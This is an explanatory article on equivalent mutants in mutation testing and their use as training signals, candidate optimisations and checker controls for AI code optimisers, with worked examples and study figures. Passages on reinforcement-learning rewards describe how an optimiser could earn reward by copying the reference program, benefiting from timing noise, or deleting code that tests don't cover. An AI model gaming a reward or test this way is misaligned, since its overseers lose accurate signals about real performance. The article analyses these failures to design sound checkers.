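# Equivalent mutants as a training signal for AI code optimisers

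## What are equivalent mutants, and how are code optimisers trained?

Mutation testing is a way to measure how good a program's tests are. A tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small change into each copy and runs the tests on all of them. Each changed copy is a mutant, and good tests should catch most of the mutants. Here is a three-line program in the language Python that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

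```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    return b
```

Changing `>` to `<` makes the program return the smaller number. A test that calls `larger(3, 5)` and expects 5 passes on the original but fails on this mutant, which returns 3. Testers say that the test kills the mutant. Changing `>` to `>=` instead makes the program take a different path only when the two numbers are equal, when returning either one gives the same result. No test can kill this mutant because it always behaves like the original, so it is called an equivalent mutant.

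Testers treat equivalent mutants as waste. But a correct optimisation, like an equivalent mutant, changes a program without changing its behaviour. Equivalent mutants, and the checks that identify them, might therefore help to train AI systems that make code faster, or to certify the code those systems write. This is now a practical question. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents moved Bun, a 535,496-line program that runs JavaScript, from the languages Zig to Rust in 11 days. The new version passed every test before the merge but introduced 19 known regressions.

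### Killing mutants and keeping score

Mutation operators are the rules that produce these changes. One operator swaps comparison signs, as above. Others replace a plus with a minus, remove a method call or shift a constant by one. Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* that a test kills a mutant only if it runs the changed code, the change alters the program's state, and that difference reaches an output the test can observe. The call `larger(4, 4)` runs the changed line of the `>=` mutant and takes a different branch than in the original program, but the output is the same.

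The usual summary of all this is the mutation score. Madeyski, Orzeszyna and colleagues (2014), in *Overcoming the Equivalent Mutant Problem*, write it as

score = K / (T − E)

where K is the number of killed mutants, T the number of all mutants and E the number of equivalent ones. The trouble lies in E. Finding it takes inspection by hand, since no procedure can settle equivalence for every program, and so testers often leave E out and compute K / T. Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants, of which 5 are equivalent, and the tests kill 80. The true score is 80/95, or 84%. The simplified score is 80%, and no test suite, however good, could raise it above 95%.

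The time equivalent mutants waste is probably a worse problem than the distorted score. In the same example, a developer has 20 surviving mutants to look through, and 5 of them can never lead to a better test. Schuler and Zeller (2010), in *(Un-)Covering Equivalent Mutants*, judged by hand 140 undetected mutants from seven Java programs. They found that 45% were equivalent, although equivalent mutants made up only 7.39% of all mutants. Judging each mutant took about 15 minutes on average and 130 in the worst case. Better tests raise the proportion of equivalent mutants among the survivors, because they remove only mutants that are not equivalent, and a perfect test suite would leave only equivalent ones.

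Researchers often estimate that 4% to 39% of all mutants are equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeats this range and cites Madeyski and colleagues, who classified 50 surviving mutants by hand in each of four Java projects. Scaled up to all mutants, their samples give about 4%, 5% and 7% for three large Apache libraries, and 39% for Barbecue, a small barcode library whose tests covered only half of its branches. The upper end of the range therefore comes from 50 mutants in one weakly tested project. Kushigian and colleagues later classified 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects and estimated rates from 1.84% to 5.24%, with a median of 2.97%. *Mutation Analysis* (2022), which discusses mutants as a way to compare automatic testing tools, gives 10% to 40%.

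Part of the spread comes from the choice of mutation operators. Some older tools replaced a value with its absolute value, which changes nothing if the value is never negative. Modern tools have dropped this operator. Using language models to write mutants raises the rate again. In *LLMorpheus* (2024), 105 of 517 surviving mutants were equivalent, against 5 of 430 from StrykerJS, a rule-based tool. This is a problem for testers, but it might help somebody who collects examples of unchanged behaviour.

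### What counts as the same behaviour

Call the existing program P; it is the reference program, whose behaviour a faster version must keep. Call the rewrite P′, and let I be the set of all allowed inputs. The two are equivalent if

out(P, x) = out(P′, x) for every x in I.

López, Kushik and Yevtushenko (2018), in *Source Code Optimization using Equivalent Mutants*, use a weaker relation, equivalence on tested inputs. They fix a finite set M of inputs and require the two programs to agree only on M. This relation is useful because a computer can check it by running both programs on M, provided the programs are deterministic (the same input always produces the same output).

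The value of such a check depends on which inputs are in M. If M contains only the pair (4, 4), even the `<` mutant, which returns the smaller number, is equivalent to `larger` on tested inputs. A function of two true-or-false values has only four possible inputs, so testing all four shows whether a mutant is equivalent. López and colleagues defend their choice partly because many programs only ever receive a subset of their possible inputs. That is fair for a component with a narrow job, but harder to accept for something like Bun, whose test suite made more than a million checks on each platform. According to Sumner, most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently, which is the opposite of an equivalent mutant.

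Both definitions depend on several conventions that must be settled first, including which inputs are allowed. The `>=` mutant is equivalent for whole numbers, but floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, include a positive and a negative zero, which compare as equal but print differently. Given 0.0 and −0.0, the original returns −0.0 and the mutant returns 0.0, so a test can kill the mutant.

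Equivalence also needs a rule for errors. In Bun, the old code for reading 16-bit text ignored a leftover byte at the end, while the Rust function that replaced it stopped the whole program. Bun's team counted this as a regression and went back to ignoring the byte. Bounds checks are a less clear case. On macOS and Linux, the old release builds did not check for accesses outside a list, but the new ones do. An old off-by-one mistake that would have written past the end of a list now halts the program. Whether this breaks equivalence or exposes a fault depends on whether the silent overrun counts as behaviour worth keeping.

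Tests also have to handle programs that run forever on some inputs and so produce no output to compare. A test with a time limit can't distinguish an endless program from one that is too slow to finish in time, so the designer of the test has to decide whether a timeout counts as a difference.

Rounding causes the most trouble in numerical code. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Many ways to speed up a long sum, such as splitting it among processors, change the order, so a check for exact equality would reject them. A check with a tolerance can let differences build up, because ten rewrites in a row may each stay within the tolerance of the one before while the last is well outside the tolerance of the original.

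A definition of equivalence also has to settle whether running time counts as behaviour. Kushigian and colleagues treat a mutant that produces the same value but takes ten times as long as equivalent, because they count only what a test can observe by calling the program's ordinary interfaces, and they exclude tests based on timing. Anyone who optimises code has to make the same choice, because if speed were part of behaviour, no faster program could be equivalent to a slower one.

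### How a code optimiser learns

A learned code optimiser is a model that rewrites a program to make it faster or smaller. The simpler way to train one is supervised learning. Researchers collect pairs of programs, each with a slow version and a faster one, and train the model to produce the faster version from the slow one. PIE, a 2024 project by Shypula and colleagues, uses such pairs. This training doesn't need an equivalence checker while it runs, but researchers need one when they collect the pairs, because a pair whose programs behave differently teaches the model to introduce bugs. The model gets no feedback on how its own programs perform.

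Reinforcement learning supplies that feedback. The model receives a task and writes a program. An equivalence checker accepts or rejects the program, and a timer measures how long it runs. The checker may be a set of tests, a solver, a proof checker or another model. A formula combines the verdict and the time into one number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Meta, with tests as the checker. Their models solve competitive-programming problems from scratch instead of speeding up a given program, but the reward still depends on correctness and speed. In one version, a wrong program gets −1 and a correct one gets 1 − q, where q is its rank among human solutions, from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest.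 Speed counts only if the program is correct, because otherwise a program that immediately returned a wrong answer could score well.

The timer matters as much as the checker. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded only correctness, 43.5% of attempts by a model with 7 billion parameters were correct, but only 18.0% were both correct and in the faster half of human solutions. The problem is worse for a system that starts from a reference program. If the reward comes only from the checker, the system can earn full marks with a no-gain rewrite, which is equivalent to the reference but no faster, and the easiest way to produce one is to copy the reference exactly.

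The model is trained with a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has it answer the same prompt several times and scores each answer against the rest of the group. For example, if one answer is wrong and three are correct at rising speed, their rewards might be −1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Subtracting the mean of 0.1 gives scores of −1.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and training makes the three answers with positive scores more likely and the wrong one less likely. An answer's score depends on the other answers in its group. If the wrong answer had been another fast program worth 0.8, the mean would have been 0.55, and the slow but correct answer worth 0.2 would have scored −0.35, so training would have made it less likely. If all four rewards are equal, every score is zero and the group provides no training signal. Chambon and colleagues report that this could happen to 40–50% of groups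 early in a run with all-or-nothing speed rewards, and that drawing more answers per prompt, 16 in their main runs, helped. Standard GRPO also divides the scores by the group's standard deviation, but they left that step out, partly because it can inflate a difference caused by a single timing fluctuation.

### Three roles for an equivalent mutant

An equivalent mutant could serve such a system as a candidate optimisation. López and colleagues proposed generating mutants of a program, discarding those whose outputs differ from the original's on the tested inputs, and keeping the fastest of the rest. This method is useful only if some equivalent mutants run faster than the original.

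An equivalent mutant could also be a labelled example of "same behaviour". This use requires a pair of programs and a trustworthy verdict, and the programs' speed doesn't matter. Shu and colleagues use 3,302 Java pairs and 1,088 C pairs to train and test models that judge equivalence. Mutants suit this purpose because both equivalent and non-equivalent ones differ from the original by a small edit, so a model can infer little from the amount of changed text. Labelling that many pairs by hand would be slow, though, taking about 370 hours at the 5 minutes per mutant that Kushigian and colleagues needed, and more than 1,000 hours at Schuler and Zeller's pace. The pairs also come from just 37 programs, and a model that has learned to judge one-token edits may not be able to judge a new algorithm.

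The remaining role is that of a control, a sample with a known answer that shows whether an instrument works. A checker makes a false reject if it fails a mutant known to be equivalent, and a false accept if it passes one known to behave differently. A timer needs controls too, and the simplest is an exact copy of the program, whose true speed-up is 1. Chambon and colleagues cite a finding from PIE that raw timing on small tests can show a speed-up of 1.91 times on identical code. With such a timer, a model could leave a program unchanged and still be rewarded for nearly doubling its speed. An equivalent mutant can replace the exact copy if it compiles to the same machine code as the original. Other equivalent mutants may run faster or slower, so they can test a checker but can't test a timer without further measurement.

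## Can an equivalent mutant be a faster program?

An equivalent mutant can run faster than the original, and sometimes a one-character change is enough. Arcaini, Gargantini and colleagues (2016), in *A novel use of equivalent mutants for static anomaly detection*, describe a function that finds the largest number in an array. It stores the position of the largest number so far and updates it whenever the next number is greater than or equal to that number. If `>=` is changed to `>`, the function skips the update when the two numbers are equal but still returns the same result. On an array of four equal numbers, the original makes three updates and the mutant makes none. If all the numbers differ, both versions do the same work. The mutant is equivalent only because the function returns the number itself. If it returned the position, and several numbers tied for largest, the original would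 return the position of the last one and the mutant the position of the first.

Arcaini and colleagues argue that testers should welcome such mutants. They say a program has a flaw, or "static anomaly", if it has an equivalent mutant that scores better on a chosen quality, such as readability or efficiency. Finding a flaw usually requires checking both equivalence and quality, but some mutation operators guarantee one of them. Renaming a variable never changes what a program does, so only quality needs checking. Deleting a statement always makes a program shorter, so if the goal is shorter code, only equivalence needs checking. Changing a comparison sign guarantees neither equivalence nor speed, so both need checking.

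They did not time the array example, because they measured efficiency by the average number of statements a program executes. In their experiment on real C code, they looked for useless statements by deleting about 82,000 statements, one at a time, from programs that included parts of the version-control system Git and the text editor Vim. About 5,700 of these deletions passed the equivalence check, which compiled both versions with an optimising compiler and accepted the mutant if the compiled code was identical. These mutants have shorter source code, but they can't be faster, because the computer runs the same instructions as before.

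### Searching one change at a time

López and colleagues used this idea to search for faster programs. They wanted changes that compilers don't already make, so they left out mutation operators such as statement deletion and kept three. One swaps comparison signs, as in the array example, and another swaps arithmetic operators, such as `+` for `*`. The third swaps shortcut assignments, so `i += 2`, which adds 2 to `i`, becomes `i *= 2`, which doubles it. If `i` is a loop counter, doubling it can end the loop much sooner.

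The search needs a program, the three operators and a finite set M of test inputs. It works as follows:

1. Run the original program on every input in M and add up the running times. The original is the best program so far.
2. Apply each operator wherever it fits, making one mutant per change.
3. Compile each mutant and discard it if it does not compile.
4. Run the mutant on the inputs in M, and discard it at the first output that differs from the best program's output.
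5. If the mutant's total time is lower than the best program's, make it the new best program.

Every mutant contains a single change to the original, so the search cannot combine two improvements. The search also has no time limit, so a mutant that never terminates would stall it. Because the search accepts any lower total time, timing noise can decide between two programs of about the same speed.

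López and colleagues tried the search on one program, a Java function that turns a string of binary digits into a number. To convert 1101, the function reads the digits from right to left, multiplies them by 1, 2, 4 and 8, and adds up the results to get 13. It finds the multipliers after the first wastefully, by stepping a counter `i` through the even numbers and checking whether each one is a power of two. For 1101 it tries 2, 4, 6 and 8 and rejects only the 6. For a string of 30 digits it tries all 268,435,456 even numbers up to 2^29 to find 29 powers of two.

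The mutant of interest doubles `i` after each digit instead of adding 2. The counter then goes from 2 to 4 to 8, and a 30-digit string takes only 29 passes through the loop. The mutant cut the total time for the three inputs in M from 5.857 to 0.463 seconds, making the function about 13 times faster. López and colleagues also translated the function into C. The original took 14.596 seconds without compiler optimisation and 4.878 seconds at the highest optimisation setting of gcc, a widely used compiler. The mutant took 0.022 seconds without compiler optimisation, about 220 times faster than the optimised original.

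So a one-character change can make an improvement that a good compiler misses. But the gain depends on how slow the original was. Few programmers would look through 268 million numbers for powers of two, and Java has a built-in function for this conversion. One hand-picked function also can't show how often searching for such changes would help with ordinary code. López and colleagues say a thorough evaluation is perhaps the most important task left.

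### Is the faster mutant really equivalent?

López and colleagues say that the mutant is equivalent on all inputs, not only those in M. They reason that the function adds to its result only when `i` is a power of two, and that the next power of two after `i` is always 2 × `i`. That is true in ordinary arithmetic, but a Java `int` has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2^31 − 1.

Tracing the code by hand shows that the two programs differ on a string of 31 digits. In both, the last useful value of `i` is 2^30. The original then adds 2, which takes `i` past the loop's limit, and the function returns the right answer. The mutant doubles `i` to 2^31, one more than an `int` can hold, so Java wraps it to −2,147,483,648. That is below the loop's limit, so the loop runs again, tries to read a 32nd digit and stops with an error.

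Such inputs are common. The numbers that need 31 binary digits run from 1,073,741,824 to 2,147,483,647 and make up half of all non-negative `int` values. The set M contained only the strings 0 and 1, for which the function never enters the loop, and one string of 30 digits. A 31-digit string would have been enough to reject the mutant. The optimisation is sound, and a 64-bit counter would make the mutant equivalent.

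A shorter example from López and colleagues fails for a different reason. A counter starts at 1 and goes up by 3 until it passes a limit N, and the loop body runs whenever the counter divides 3^19 (1,162,261,467). The mutant multiplies the counter by 3 instead. The only divisors of 3^19 are powers of 3, and the original counter takes the values 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on, which are never multiples of 3. The original therefore runs the body once, at 1. With N = 30, the mutant runs it four times, at 1, 3, 9 and 27. Unless repeating the body makes no difference, the programs behave differently for any N of 3 or more. If both loops started at 3, they would agree, because the sequence 3, 6, 9 and so on contains all the later powers of 3. Both mistakes are easy to miss when reading the code, but a single well-chosen test would reveal either one.

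### How often do harmless changes save time?

Genetic improvement is an older and broader form of the same search. It makes small edits to an existing program, such as deleting, copying or swapping statements, and looks for a sequence of edits that makes the program better, for example faster. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) mentions a search that produced code 70 times faster on average for Bowtie2, a widely used DNA-sequencing program. The best search in *Empirical Comparison of Runtime Improvement Approaches* (2025) cut the running time of MiniSAT, a program that solves logic problems, by only 18.05%. These figures are the best results of whole searches, so they don't show how often a single harmless change saves time.

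Changes that look harmless are common. In *Software mutational robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2013) call a mutation neutral if the program still passes its tests, which is equivalence on tested inputs with the test suite as M. They deleted, copied and swapped random pieces of code in 22 programs, changing only code that the tests ran, and 36.8% of the mutants were neutral. Even for four small sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction, between 21% and 30% of the mutants were neutral.

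Schulte and colleagues then examined 35 neutral mutants of bubble sort by hand. Twelve printed different spacing and two changed the program's return value, differences that the tests ignored. The other 21 showed no outward difference, but the researchers judged that 20 of them might run at a different speed. They did not time these mutants, but their descriptions suggest that many would be slower. Six did extra or redundant computation, three had redundant conditions and one had lost an optimisation. The remaining ten changed internal details. One such change was dropping an unnecessary assignment, which might save a little time.

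Sánchez, Delgado-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Performance mutation testing*, proposed using slower equivalent mutants to check whether a program's performance tests would detect a slowdown. They added that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied how equivalent mutants affect performance. Delgado-Pérez, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Mutation Testing*, followed this up on three open-source C++ programs, using the three operators that López and colleagues had chosen. Of 587 mutants, 251 passed the tests, and 150 of those were slower than the original in at least one test.

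That number is probably too high. The researchers counted a mutant as slower if any one test showed a slowdown at a 10% significance level. With 20 independent tests, a mutant whose speed had not changed would have an 88% chance of being counted as slower. At a 1% level, the count fell to 105. The researchers looked only for slowdowns, so the experiment does not show how many mutants were faster.

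Correctness is a more worrying problem for López's method. Delgado-Pérez and colleagues manually reviewed the 63 mutants that had passed the tests and shown no slowdown, and believed only 6 kept the original behaviour. The other 57 had probably survived because the tests were too weak. If the rest of the 251 were similar, a search for fast mutants in these programs would mostly have been choosing among programs with bugs. One of the six changed `>` to `>=`, so the program reserved new memory even when it already had exactly enough. This mutant is the reverse of the array example because it does more work to produce the same results.

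Deliberate slowdowns were much more likely to preserve behaviour. Delgado-Pérez and colleagues designed seven operators based on common performance bugs. One removes the statement that ends a loop once the program has found its answer. Another replaces each use of a stored value with a call to the function that computes it. The operators apply only under certain conditions. For example, the stored value must not change between uses. Of 241 mutants, 194 passed the tests. The researchers reviewed the 37 of these that showed no slowdown and found that 32 preserved the original behaviour. gcc's optimisations undid only two of the 241 mutants. *Identifying and Replicating Code Patterns Driving Performance Regressions in Software Systems* (2025) extends this approach with operators based on slowdowns in real software.

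Reversing any of these mutations gives an optimisation, with the mutant as the slow program and the original as the fast one. Pairs of slow and fast programs could therefore be made by slowing down good code, instead of changing code at random and hoping it gets faster. But the pairs would contain only the kinds of slowness that somebody thought to write a mutation operator for.

Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, counted faster variants. They searched for edits to JCodec, a Java program for handling video, and compared standard edits with code written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long out of date. The medium prompt named the project and asked for five different versions of a piece of code, but did not ask for faster ones. The detailed prompt added an example of an edit that had made JCodec faster.

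| Kind of edit | Tried | Passed the tests | Ran faster | Faster, as a share of those that passed | Best saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, delete, replace or swap statements | 990 | 105 | 71 | 68% | 508 ms |
| Insert `break`, `continue` or `return` | 948 | 264 | 136 | 52% | 313 ms |
| Language model, medium prompt | 990 | 520 | 164 | 32% | 395 ms |
| Language model, detailed prompt | 990 | 369 | 196 | 53% | 316 ms |

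A high pass rate is weak evidence that edits will make a program faster. With the medium prompt, the model's edits passed the tests five times as often as the standard statement edits did, but a much smaller share of the passing edits made the program faster. The largest speedup came from a standard edit.

The shares in the table probably exaggerate how often a harmless edit saves time. Brownlee and colleagues edited only the parts of JCodec where it spends most of its time. They also used local search, which typically builds new patches on the best one so far, so one good edit can count many times. Inserted `return` statements are especially suspect because they save time by skipping the rest of a function, and they pass the tests whenever no test depends on the skipped work.

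### Learning which changes to try

Most genetic improvement tools choose the next mutation operator at random. *Enhancing Software Runtime with Reinforcement Learning-Driven Mutation Operator Selection in Genetic Improvement* (Bose, Hanna and Petke, 2025) instead uses bandit algorithms, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to choose whether to delete, insert or replace a statement. The algorithm observes the result of each choice and gradually favours the operators that have done well. The best of the four algorithms tested, UCB, also gives extra weight to operators it has rarely used, in case their early results were unlucky. With UCB, 44% of the variants compiled and passed all tests, compared with 22% for random choice.

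The learner in this system learns only which kind of edit to try next; it doesn't write code. Doubling the pass rate may not double the number of faster programs, since some operators just break programs less often. Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin*, tested random edits on ten Java programs and found that deleting a statement had the highest median pass rate, 30.2%, followed by swapping two statements, at 23.6%. A learner could raise its pass rate just by deleting more often, and some of those deletions would pass only because no test depended on the deleted code.

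Automatic bug fixing provides a precedent for this. *Reinforcement Learning for Mutation Operator Selection in Automated Program Repair* (2023) compares learned and random choice of mutation operators on 353 real bugs. Learned choice produced more variants that passed the tests, but did not noticeably increase the number of bugs fixed.

### Why keep a change that gains nothing?

A neutral change that saves no time can still make a later improvement possible. *A Search for Improved Performance in Regular Expressions* (2017) describes an existing program as a local optimum, meaning that it is already better than the programs closest to it. To find something better, a search may have to go through programs that are no faster, or even slower. This Python function, which counts how often the largest number in a list occurs, is an example:

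```
def count_top(v):
    n = 0
    for x in v:
        if x == max(v): n += 1
    return n
```

For a list of 1,000 numbers, the function searches for the maximum 1,000 times. Adding the line `m = max(v)` before the loop makes the program slightly slower, because it now does 1,001 searches. Replacing `max(v)` inside the loop with `m` then reduces the total to one. The edits can't be made in the opposite order, because the loop would use `m` before it exists and the program would crash. A search that keeps only faster programs would therefore discard the first edit and never reach the second. The first edit also changes what happens with an empty list, where the original returns 0 but the new line causes an error, so it needs a guard unless the allowed inputs exclude empty lists.

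Neutral changes can take a search far from the original program. Schulte and colleagues started with a sorting program of 175 assembly instructions, applied random changes and kept only variants that passed the tests. They ended with 100 variants, each 250 neutral changes away from the original. The programs grew longer unless the researchers limited their length. Testing after every change makes such distances possible. When Petke and colleagues made one statement edit, 12–34% of variants passed the tests, but when they applied five at once, only 2–6% did.

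Some useful changes are larger than a single operator or statement. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reports that switching to a different library often leaves the tests passing and can make better performance possible. Sánchez and colleagues give an example of such a change that makes the program slower. Their mutant copies a hash set, which can usually find an item almost at once, into a list, which has to be searched item by item. The answers stay the same, so the reverse change would be an optimisation.

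Tests are the only check on each step in a long chain of neutral changes, so the differences they miss can build up over 250 steps.

A rewrite that gains no speed may therefore be useful if a learned code optimiser will continue editing from it, but it has no value as a final answer. A model that writes a whole new version at once can make both edits to `count_top` together, so it has less need for the slower intermediate program.

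## How well can equivalent mutants be identified?

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. The proof takes only a few lines. Let M be any program that needs no input, and consider this function:

```
def f(x):
    if 1 > 2: run(M)
    return 0
```

The function never runs M and always returns 0. Changing `>` to `<` gives a mutant that first runs M and then returns 0. The mutant is equivalent to the original only if M eventually stops, because otherwise it never returns. A procedure that could identify every equivalent mutant could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. For the result about mutants, testers usually cite *Two Notions of Correctness and Their Relation to Testing* by Budd and Angluin (1982).

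Excluding programs that run forever does not make equivalence decidable. For example, a program could run M for x steps, where x is the input, and return 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always finishes, and it is equivalent to `return 0` only if M never stops. If M does stop, testing increasingly large inputs would eventually reveal it, but no amount of testing could show that M never stops.

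The theorem rules out a method that always works, but a method can still work often. A single input on which two programs give different outputs proves that they are not equivalent. For some restricted kinds of program, such as finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory), a procedure can always decide equivalence. The same is true if the programs always finish and have finitely many possible inputs, because a computer can try them all. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, which take about four seconds to test at a billion tests a second. A function of two such numbers has 2^64 input pairs, which would take about 585 years at the same rate. Solvers can avoid testing each input by reasoning about all of them at once, though they sometimes stop without an answer. An equivalence checker therefore needs a third verdict, "inconclusive",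 besides "equivalent" and "different".

### Comparing the compiled programs

The simplest useful checker is a compiler. Trivial Compiler Equivalence compiles the original and the mutant with the same optimisation settings and classifies the mutant as equivalent if the two output files are identical byte for byte. Suppose a C function ends with `return x`, where `x` is a local variable, and a mutation changes this to `return x++`. The mutant still returns the old value of `x`, and nothing reads `x` after the increment. An optimising compiler removes the increment, so the two files match.

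In *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (2017), Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues tested this check on parts of 12 large open-source programs. It identified 9,551 of 129,161 C mutants (7.4%) and 3,904 of 68,183 Java mutants (5.7%) as equivalent. To estimate how many equivalent mutants it misses, they ran it on smaller, hand-labelled collections. It found about 300 of 990 known equivalents in C (30%) and 105 of 196 in Java (54%).

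Those results depend on optimisation. Without it, the C check found only 101 of the 990. The standard Java compiler does little optimisation and found none of the 196, so the researchers added a separate optimiser called Soot. Different settings also catch different mutants. On the large C programs, gcc's highest optimisation level found 84% of the equivalents that four settings found between them. The process took less than three seconds per mutant, nearly all of it spent compiling.

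A match is strong evidence of equivalence because the computer runs the same instructions for both programs, but it doesn't quite prove that the source programs are equivalent. A compiler bug could erase a real difference, and C leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two programs that match under one compiler may behave differently under another.

A mismatch, by contrast, doesn't show that two programs behave differently. Compilers simplify code by recognising particular local patterns, so they can turn equivalent programs into different instructions. The check therefore finds some kinds of equivalent mutant much more easily than others. In the hand-labelled C programs, it caught 45% of the mutants that changed the program's state without affecting the output, but only 25% of those that never changed the state and 6% of those in code that could never run.

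*An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser, 2024) studied mutants that students had written for ten Java classes. It estimated that the plain check found 16.7% of the equivalent ones and that a version with an extra optimiser found 41.5%. Both versions missed a mutant that changes `>` to `>=` in a function returning the larger of two whole numbers, the same change as in the `larger` example at the start.

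They also missed a mutant that adds 0.0 to the length of a complex number. Adding 0.0 turns −0.0 into 0.0, so the mutant is equivalent only because the length is never −0.0. A compiler would have to establish that before it could delete the addition.

### Training language models to detect equivalent mutants

Language models might recognise equivalent mutants that compile to different machine code from the original program. Shu and colleagues tested 13 families of models on the Java and C pairs described earlier, which come from MutantBench, a combination of several older sets of labelled mutants. They used half the pairs for training and half for testing, and compared five ways of using a model.

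Two of these methods use embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a piece of code. Both train a small classifier to predict from the embeddings whether the programs are equivalent, and one also trains the model itself. Two others ask the model whether the programs are equivalent, one with no examples and one with three worked examples. The last method trains the model to answer that question.

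The results below are for the model with the highest F1 score under each method. Precision is the share of a detector's verdicts that are right, recall is the share of cases it finds, and F1 combines the two. Shu and colleagues calculated each measure separately for equivalent and non-equivalent mutants and averaged the results, so a detector that always answered "not equivalent" would have a recall of 50%.

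| Method | Best on Java | Precision / recall / F1 (%) | Best on C | Precision / recall / F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen embeddings | CodeT5+ | 96.0 / 75.7 / 81.9 | UniXCoder | 76.0 / 74.4 / 75.2 |
| Trained embeddings | UniXCoder | 94.3 / 81.8 / 86.6 | CodeT5+ | 90.9 / 92.3 / 91.6 |
| Question, no examples | Qwen2.5-Coder | 60.2 / 61.0 / 60.5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.1 / 53.2 / 30.1 |
| Question, three examples | Qwen2.5-Coder | 56.8 / 55.7 / 56.1 | Llama 3 | 62.4 / 72.1 / 59.5 |
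| Trained to answer the question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8 / 77.0 / 82.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.7 / 90.0 / 88.8 |

The averages obscure the fact that the best Java detector, UniXCoder with trained embeddings, missed more than a third of the equivalent mutants. They imply that it correctly identified 160 of the 249 in the test set, missed the other 89, and wrongly labelled 9 other mutants equivalent. About 95% of its "equivalent" verdicts were therefore right.

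Even the 95% precision depends on how common equivalent mutants are. They made up 15% of the Java test set, while Kushigian and colleagues found a median of about 3% in real projects. With the same error rates on 10,000 mutants, 300 of them equivalent, the detector would find 193 of the 300 and wrongly label 62 of the other 9,700 as equivalent. Almost a quarter of its "equivalent" labels would then be wrong.

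The best C detector would do much worse. Five out of six C mutants in MutantBench are equivalent, so a detector can label nearly every mutant equivalent and still score well. The best C detector wrongly labelled 11 of the 91 non-equivalent mutants in the test set (12%) as equivalent. If only 3% of mutants were equivalent, about four out of five of its "equivalent" labels would be wrong. Running tests first would lower that share by removing many non-equivalent mutants, but the ones left would probably be the hardest to judge.

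The test may also have been too easy. Shu and colleagues divided the pairs at random, so mutants of the same program could appear in both the training and test halves. *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2024), an earlier study of the same Java data, counted 328 methods (Java's name for functions) in it, or about ten pairs per method. A detector could have trained on several mutants of a method before seeing another in the test, so the scores don't show how well it would do on a new program.

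Shu and colleagues also report that language models beat the compiler check by a wide margin, but much of that margin comes from the scoring. They counted every mutant that failed to compile as a wrong verdict, which reduced the check's average precision in C to 5.9%. When they scored failed compilations as "not equivalent" and measured precision only for equivalent mutants, as is usual, the check's precision was 100%.

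The researchers examined 129 of the models' mistakes by hand. Thirty-seven involved operators such as `++` and `--`, which change a variable as a side effect. Another 33 involved comparisons that overlap but aren't identical, and in 32 the model overlooked something that earlier lines of the method had established. In one case, the model called a mutant of an aircraft collision-avoidance program equivalent to the original, although the original checked that the vertical separation was at least the minimum and the mutant checked that it was exactly the minimum.

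The low scores from simply asking a model are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The newest models in the study date from 2024, and its version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023. The prompts also asked for only a "yes" or "no", and none of the models was built to reason before answering.

### Newer models and larger rewrites

An optimiser usually changes much more than one operator. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs with larger differences, such as a new algorithm or a reorganised loop. Half of the pairs are equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. Of the 17 models tested, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 78.0% of its verdicts correct.

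For GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones. A compiler had produced the equivalent pairs by organising the same calculation in different ways, for example by copying data into faster memory first. These changes are real optimisations, and a training system that used o3-mini as its checker would have rejected most of them.

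The high score on non-equivalent pairs is weak evidence that models can detect subtle faults, because each of those pairs came from two different calculations. Li and colleagues also took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and removed a line that makes parallel threads wait for each other, so that a thread could read data before another had finished writing it. They made two such faulty versions, and o3-mini called both equivalent to the original. The model could therefore accept a faulty program that looked almost the same as the original, as well as reject a correct one that looked very different.

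Later studies found that the direction of the error varies by model. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that each model tested leaned towards either false accepts or false rejects. OpenAI's o4-mini leaned towards false rejects, correctly classifying 93% of non-equivalent Python programs but 80% of equivalent ones with different designs. On average, the models leaned towards false accepts. Changing the judge can therefore change which error a training system makes more often.

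Small edits can also cause an LLM to misjudge whether two programs are equivalent. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) introduced CETBench, which gives models only the code, whereas EquiBench also includes a problem description for its programming-contest pairs.

A judge can also look accurate because researchers can measure only one of its two kinds of error. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted programs into groups it judged equivalent. When the researchers ran the programs, the groups were more than 93% pure, meaning the model rarely grouped programs that behaved differently. They could not measure how often it separated equivalent programs, because programs that agree on every test may still differ on some other input.

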